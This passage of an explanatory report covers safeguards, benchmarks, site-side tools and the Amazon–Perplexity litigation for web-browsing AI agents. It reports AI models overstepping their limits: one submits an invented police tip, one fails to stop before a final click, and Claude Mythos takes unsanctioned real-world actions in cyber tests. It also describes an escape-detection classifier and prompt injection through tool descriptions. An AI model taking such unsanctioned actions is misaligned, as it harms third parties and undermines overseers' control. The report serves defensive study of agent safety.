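| Cancel a stranger's reservation | Only if the place is still free | The stranger | The stranger's or the business's permission |
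| Send the police an invented tip | Only partly, by a later correction | Police, families and possible suspects | None that a user could give |

The last column matters because most safeguards require only the user's approval. Bird could approve a booking for Bird, but Bird's approval would not have entitled the agent to cancel another customer's place. The harness should refuse actions like the last two even if the user approves them.

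A fixed list of dangerous button names is not enough, because the same label can do different things on different sites. "Reserve" might hold a room for free on one site and charge a card immediately on another. When the terms are unclear, it is safer to treat the action as irreversible.

### Limits the harness can enforce

In a read-only mode, the harness lets the model open pages, scroll and read, but blocks any request that appears to change something on a server. The harness enforces this in code, so the block still applies if the model misjudges a form. Read-only mode would have stopped the tip if the Philadelphia form used an ordinary POST request. It would not necessarily stop an agent from reading data it should have paid for. It can also break sites that use POST for searching, and it lets through the occasional GET link that changes something.

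Permissions by site are more flexible. The user or developer gives each site a level, such as "read", "fill in forms" or "submit", and the harness checks the level before each action. Sites without an assigned level default to "read". This default would have mattered most in Philadelphia, because a test on random pages cannot have a complete list of sites in advance. But one level covers very different actions. For example, an agent with permission to submit forms on a booking site can reserve a refundable room or buy a non-refundable one.

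A spending limit should cover the whole task, because a limit on each purchase doesn't stop repeated purchases. Suppose the user in the Lisbon example sets a limit of €450 per purchase, and the room costs €402 for three nights at €134 a night. The agent clicks "Reserve", the harness wrongly reports that nothing changed, and the agent clicks twice more. Each booking is below the limit, but the total is €1,206. A €450 cap on total spending for the task would stop the second payment. The card or payment service should enforce the cap, because a limit written only in the prompt depends on the model adding correctly and following the instruction. Even a total cap can miss a free trial that later renews every month for a fee, and it doesn't prevent harm that costs no money, such as the tip.

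Having the user log in keeps passwords away from the model. When a login page appears, the harness pauses the agent and stops taking screenshots. The user types the password into the browser, and the agent resumes once the account is open. The account is still at risk, because the agent can then do almost anything the user could. A separate account with fewer permissions reduces that risk where the site offers one. Having the user log in would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the form was open to everyone.

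### Asking the user first

Confirmation is the most adaptable control because a person can consider details that no rule anticipated. A careful version works as follows:

1. The harness recognises a consequential action and holds it back before the click.
2. It reads the price, recipient, terms and form contents from the page itself, since the agent's own summary may be wrong.
3. It shows these details to the user, together with the name of the site and whether the action can be undone.
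4. If the user approves, it reads the page again and cancels the approval if anything important has changed.
5. It carries out the action once and records what the user approved.

The fourth step deals with prices and availability that change while the user is deciding. The second step guards against a mistake the user could not otherwise catch. If the agent has selected the €118 non-refundable rate but reports that it found "a refundable room for €118", a user who sees only that sentence will probably approve.

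Many users will also approve requests without reading them, particularly if the agent asks often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 20 are consequential and one of those 20 is a mistake. If the agent asks only about the 20, a user who reads carefully might catch the mistake 90% of the time. If it asks about all 1,000 and the user starts approving out of habit, that might fall to 20%, raising the chance of harm from 10% to 80%. These numbers are invented, and the real effect will vary between people, but the example shows why asking users to approve every click can be less safe than asking them to approve only a few purchases and messages.

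A harness that rarely asks for confirmation has to recognise which actions matter, and it may miss one that looks trivial, such as submitting a form with a single text box. Confirmation also requires someone available to answer. Nobody was waiting to approve example tasks in Anthropic's automated test, so a rule requiring confirmation would have had to block the submission when no answer came.

### Automatic checks and logs

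A second model can review actions when no person is available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its test environments that checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is sensible because it prevents a persistent model from trying another route. But a classifier with those targets could easily miss the Philadelphia tip, in which the model had internet access by design and filled in a public form.

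A check that compares each action with the user's request can also miss mistakes, because a harmful action may still match the request. Anthropic had asked for example tasks on web pages, and filling in a form fits that request. The reviewing model would also have needed to consider the effect on the people who receive the form.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in the company's own tests. This is a useful minimum, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like, so the result is weaker evidence of how the tools will handle a mistake nobody has seen yet.

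Logs can help people correct an agent's mistake sooner, though they cannot prevent the first one. For each submission, the harness should store the site, the exact contents of the form, the time and who approved it. It should also send an alert when an agent submits anything to a site outside the approved list. A daily review of these alerts might have found the tip within a day rather than after 72 days.

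Searching general records afterwards is much harder. When Anthropic looked for incidents in its cybersecurity tests, its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity, but it mainly looked for serious security breaches, which leave more obvious traces than a polite message submitted through a web form.

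### Testing whether agents follow rules

Ordinary benchmarks can give an agent credit for a task it finished in an unacceptable way. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with 222 workplace tasks on test copies of business software. Each task comes with policies, short rules such as getting the user's consent before a certain kind of action. The benchmark reports both the usual completion rate and completion under policy (CuP), which counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking any applicable policy.

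If an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 12 of the 30, its completion rate is 30% and its CuP is 18%. Levy and colleagues tested three open agents and found that their average CuP was less than two-thirds of their average completion rate, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved at least one violation.

Those agents are old, and current models may follow written policies better. The method is still useful because a developer can add a company's own rules and check whether a new version of an agent follows them. But it only measures whether an agent follows rules that someone thought to write down. The Philadelphia instructions contained five prohibitions, and the model may have obeyed all of them. To test for that kind of failure, a benchmark would need to include tasks in which the harmful action breaks no stated rule, as in Aikido's simulation, and to score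 how the agent's actions affect other people.

### When the user asks for harm

When a user deliberately requests a harmful action, the model or its provider has to refuse it, because the user would approve any request for confirmation.

Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) built *SafeArena* to test whether web agents carry out harmful requests. It has 250 harmful tasks and 250 harmless ones, set on copies of four websites. The harmful tasks involve misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime or social bias. For example, a task might be to post false medical claims on a forum. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks, and one based on the open model Qwen-2-VL completed 27.3%.

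A low completion rate on harmful tasks can reflect a lack of skill rather than safety. Suppose one agent never refuses but can complete only 35% of the tasks, while another can complete 70% but refuses half, turning down easy and hard tasks equally often. Both complete 35%, but the first will become more dangerous as it gets better at operating websites. *SafeArena* therefore also grades each run on four levels: refusing at once, refusing partway, trying but failing, and completing the harmful task. Its harmless tasks show how capable the agent is and whether it avoids harm only by refusing too much.

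Both models are at least a year and a half old, so the percentages don't show how current products perform. The problems found by the two kinds of test also need different remedies. Better refusals would lower an agent's score on *SafeArena*'s harmful tasks, but they would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the model received no harmful request to refuse.

### Live websites or copies

The argument for testing on live sites is that copies leave out too much. A developer choosing sites to copy, for example, probably wouldn't include a police tip line. Testing on random live pages exposed a gap in Anthropic's instructions that a copied shop or forum might never have revealed. An agent that has only practised on copies will first encounter such pages while a customer is using it.

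The argument against is that the discovery burdens people who had not agreed to take part, in this case the police department and the victim's family. Rare mistakes also add up when companies run their models many times. If one live run in 100,000 sends an unwanted form, a million runs send about ten, and each may reach a different organisation that does not know where it came from.

In cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer runs its tests this way. The rate does not apply to a shopping agent, because the task was to break into systems and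 the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. But the incident does show that an agent given a task inside a simulation can still act outside it.

A model that has been told it is in a simulation can still be connected to the internet. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A test copy therefore needs a network-level block on internet access, and someone has to check that the block works before each series of tests.

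Any task that ends in a submission should normally be run on a copy of the site. Live sites are still useful for testing reading, searching and navigation, as long as something outside the model blocks submissions. Rewriting tasks also helps, as when the revised WebVoyager benchmark changed "book" a hotel to "find" one. Telling the model to stop before the last click is weaker protection, since in Anthropic's second form case the model should have stopped there and did not.

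A test harness can let the agent work on a live website, which is more realistic than a copy, and intercept the final request. The agent fills in the form and clicks the button, and the harness saves the request instead of sending it. A scripted checker then compares the saved dates, names and amounts with the correct ones. This tests nearly the whole task without making a false booking, provided that the page has not already sent the form's contents while the agent was typing. It cannot show how the agent would react if the site rejected the card or the room had just sold out. Testing that requires either a copy of the site or a live site whose owner has agreed to take part.

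## How websites assist, identify or refuse agents

Site owners can help web agents by offering functions for them to call, which removes much of the grounding problem. Owners who don't want agents on their sites can block them, ask them to identify themselves, or sue the companies that make them.

### One booking by clicks and by function

In the Lisbon example, the agent stopped before making a reservation. Suppose the user now approves the €134 room, and the site offers a function called book_room. The agent can make the booking with one call:

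```
book_room({
  hotel: "Example Hotel, Lisbon, Portugal",
  arrival: "2027-06-12",
  departure: "2027-06-15",
  guests: 2,
  free_cancellation: true,
  max_price_per_night: 150,
  currency: "EUR"
})
```

| Detail | By clicks | In the call |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Type "Lisbon", wait for suggestions, pick the Portuguese city, find the hotel in the results | hotel |
| Dates | Open the calendar, move forward to June, click the 12 and the 15 in the right grid | arrival, departure |
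| Refund terms | Scroll to the filters, tick a checkbox, choose between two rates for the same room | free_cancellation |
| Price limit | Read each rate and compare it with €150 | max_price_per_night |
| Commitment | Click "Reserve" | Made by the call itself |

Clicking through the site takes more than a dozen actions, and most depend on the one before. If the agent calls the function instead, it cannot click the 12 in the July grid by mistake, and "2027-06-12" cannot mean 6 December. The site can also check the values before booking and return an error if the departure date comes before the arrival date.

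The model still has to supply the right values. If it writes July instead of June, the site books July, and the agent never sees a page that might have revealed the mistake. However, named fields make it easier to ask the user for approval, because the harness can display exactly what it is about to send. Separate functions for searching and booking would also let the agent search without asking and request approval only before booking.

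### WebMCP: functions declared by the page

WebMCP is a proposal to let any web page offer such functions through the browser. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to outside tools. As specification.website's *WebMCP* describes it, a page declares a tool by calling registerTool. For the hotel search, the code might look like this:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
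  name: "search_rooms",
  description: "Find available hotel rooms",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      city: { type: "string" },
      arrival: { type: "string" },
      departure: { type: "string" },
      free_cancellation: { type: "boolean" }
    },
    required: ["city", "arrival", "departure"]
  },
  execute: async (input) => { /* the site's own search code */ }
});
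```

The browser passes each tool's name, description and input schema to the agent. The schema lists the fields, the type of value each one takes, and which are required. The model chooses a tool and fills in the fields, without having to locate a button. The page then runs its own code, and the result goes back to the agent.

This code runs inside the open page, so it can use the user's existing login. The site therefore doesn't have to build a separate service for agents, but the code has the same power over the account as the page's buttons. The tools exist only while the page is open, so the agent must still find the site and navigate to the right page.

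*WebMCP* is a draft report from the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Engineers at Microsoft and Google edit the specification, which is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C standards track. Google launched an early preview in Chrome on 10 February 2026, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, and Bug0 reports that Chrome 146 included it behind an experimental setting.

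The WebMCP interface has moved from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`, so code written for the first version may need changes. MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* calls WebMCP "a standard without users". That is a software vendor's judgement rather than a survey, but agents cannot count on sites offering WebMCP tools.

### CI4A: functions built into page components

With WebMCP, each site's developers write their own tools. In *CI4A*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead added functions to the ready-made components that developers build pages from. They modified 23 kinds of component, including menus, date pickers and tables, in the popular library Ant Design. For each component, the agent receives the current data, the available functions, and the rules for their inputs, such as the date format. To set a date, it calls setValue with "2025-12-31" without opening the calendar.

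To test this, Qiu and colleagues rebuilt WebArena's pages with Ant Design and ran 182 tasks, each limited to 30 steps. Their agent, Eous, calls a component's functions when possible and otherwise clicks or types.

| Agent | Model | What it reads | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's basic agent | GPT-5 | Accessibility tree | 26.4% | 10.0 |
| MidScene | Seed-1.8 | Screenshot | 61.5% | 13.0 |
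| AgentOccam | GPT-5 | Accessibility tree | 69.2% | 9.4 |
| AgentOccam | GPT-5 | Accessibility tree and screenshot | 70.3% | 10.4 |
| Eous | GPT-5 | Accessibility tree and component data | 75.3% | 4.2 |
| Eous | GPT-5 | Numbered screenshot and component data | 86.3% | 4.7 |

The better version of Eous completed 29 more tasks than the best competing agent, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The version that read the accessibility tree completed only 11 more than AgentOccam with the same kind of view, a difference that could be due to chance. Both versions of Eous took at most half as many steps as any other agent.

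Qiu and colleagues did not run Eous without the functions, so the comparison does not isolate the functions' effect. Eous also has its own components for planning and checking its work. Its two versions had the same functions but differed by 11 points, which suggests that the view of the page still mattered. Rebuilding the sites also made their accessibility trees about a third deeper, which may have made the pages harder for agents that read those trees.

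The results for single components are more direct evidence. On nested menus, such as one for province, city and district, Eous received all the options at once, chose correctly every time and needed 1.1 steps on average. The other agents were right 74% of the time and needed 4.2 steps, because they had to open each level to see the next.

The APIs that sites already provide for programmers can also help agents. In *Beyond Browsing* (2024), Song, Xu and colleagues gave agents access to the APIs of WebArena's sites. An agent that could use both the APIs and the browser completed 38.9% of the tasks, over 24 percentage points more than an agent that only browsed. It also did better than an agent that used only the APIs.

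### What declared functions leave out

Someone has to write the functions, test them and update them whenever the site changes. Many site owners may not do this, since many have not even labelled their form fields properly. CI4A would remove most of this work for sites that use a library that supports it, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting each library by hand takes a lot of labour.

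The functions may also cover only part of the site. A shop could offer agents a function for buying a subscription but not one for cancelling it, through oversight or because cancellations cost it money. The agent would then have to find the cancellation page and click through it as a person would, so it still needs the methods described earlier.

A function may not behave as described. One called hold_room might charge the user's card immediately, and the agent could not tell this from the name or the schema. The description is also text from the site, so it can carry a prompt injection. A harness should treat the description as untrusted, ask for approval before consequential calls, and compare the result with the visible page.

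### Telling agents from people and other bots

A shop may want to admit a customer's agent while keeping out a program that copies its whole catalogue or tests stolen passwords. The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends with its requests. Site owners can refuse requests that carry a particular name, or list the name in robots.txt, a file of rules for automated visitors. Both methods depend on the agent's cooperation, because it can send a false name or ignore robots.txt. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse, Meta's personal agent, had no name of its own that Amazon could list in robots.txt.

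A **CAPTCHA** puzzle works as an access rule, showing that the site's owner wants a person present at that point. An agent that meets one should stop and tell its user. The method is crude because it treats a customer's agent and a password thief alike, and it also inconveniences customers who have no agent.

**Behavioural detection** software runs in the background, using signals such as request rate, pointer movement and the history of the network address to estimate how likely a visitor is to be automated. It can wrongly flag people with unusual habits, such as navigating entirely by keyboard. Even when the estimate is right, the site's owner cannot tell from it who sent the agent or why.

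**Signed requests** provide a more reliable identity. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. Its software uses the private key to sign each request the agent sends.
3. The site checks the signature with the public key. Without the private key, nobody else can produce a valid signature.

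The owner then knows which company runs the agent and can allow it, limit it or refuse it. The signature does not show which user the agent is working for or whether that user approved the action. Signing also works better for agents on a company's servers than for those in the user's browser, because a key copied to millions of computers would not stay secret.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and this was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Comet. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's agent.

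Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that the company intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Amazon argued that it decides who may use its store. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), it called Comet's visits trespass, even though they were made with code rather than a lockpick. It also complained that the agent gave customers a worse shopping experience. Perplexity answered that the agent works for a customer who already has an account. Customer Experience Dive reports that Perplexity compared using Comet to hiring an assistant. According to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban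 Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026), Perplexity also argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and show customers more advertising.

On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces the reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In that case, users had willingly given another company their Facebook logins. The appeals court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing to access the site after a formal warning broke the law.

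The Ninth Circuit paused the ban before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and vacated the order on 4 August. Its decision depended on where the agent's software runs. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the agent was a tool. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the court had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook.

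The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for using an AI browser. They found that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and Ropes & Gray warn that a different design could lead to a different result. For instance, OpenAI's agents can work in a browser on OpenAI's own servers, which then contact the site. OpenAI could not then rely on the fact that decided Perplexity's appeal.

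Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Terms of service after the ruling

In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms mattered in an earlier case between LinkedIn and a company called hiQ. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ did not break the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles. But the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

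On 21 September 2026, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Proof that those servers contacted Amazon's store directly would undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. As the last months of 2026 began, the case was in the district court and no injunction was in force.

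Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before filing the complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store received a notice that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

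Because these terms bind customers, a ruling that protects the agent's maker may still leave its users open to legal claims. In McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He also sees a difficult trade-off for courts, since enforcing every restriction in a site's terms could put people at serious legal risk for ordinary browsing, while ignoring such restrictions would take away a power that site owners need against hostile visitors.

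### What each side stands to lose

Users want help with tasks on accounts they are entitled to use, and they may want an agent because it ignores advertisements and compares prices elsewhere. They could lose that help if every large site admits only its own agent. But the agent's maker does not always share users' interests. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reports a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for limiting access to browsing history works.

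Site owners have a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, because mistaken orders and fraud are harder to investigate when an agent looks like an ordinary customer. Amazon's complaint to reporters that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages is a weaker reason, since a customer may be glad to avoid them. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service that sells under its own name better than a tool that operates a customer's existing account, though Muse and Comet have features of both.

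Agent makers cannot negotiate with every site, and a general-purpose agent is much less useful if large sites refuse it. Identifying the agent also makes it easy for a competitor to block. Perplexity's refusal to identify Comet is therefore understandable, but it left Amazon unable to distinguish Comet from other traffic and apply a rule to it.

Agent makers would be more willing to identify their agents if site owners limited specific risks instead of banning agents outright. For example, a shop could let a signed agent search and fill the basket but require the customer to confirm the payment. Until sites and agent makers agree on such rules, an agent that is refused should stop and tell the user, who could otherwise lose an account for breaching terms they had not read.
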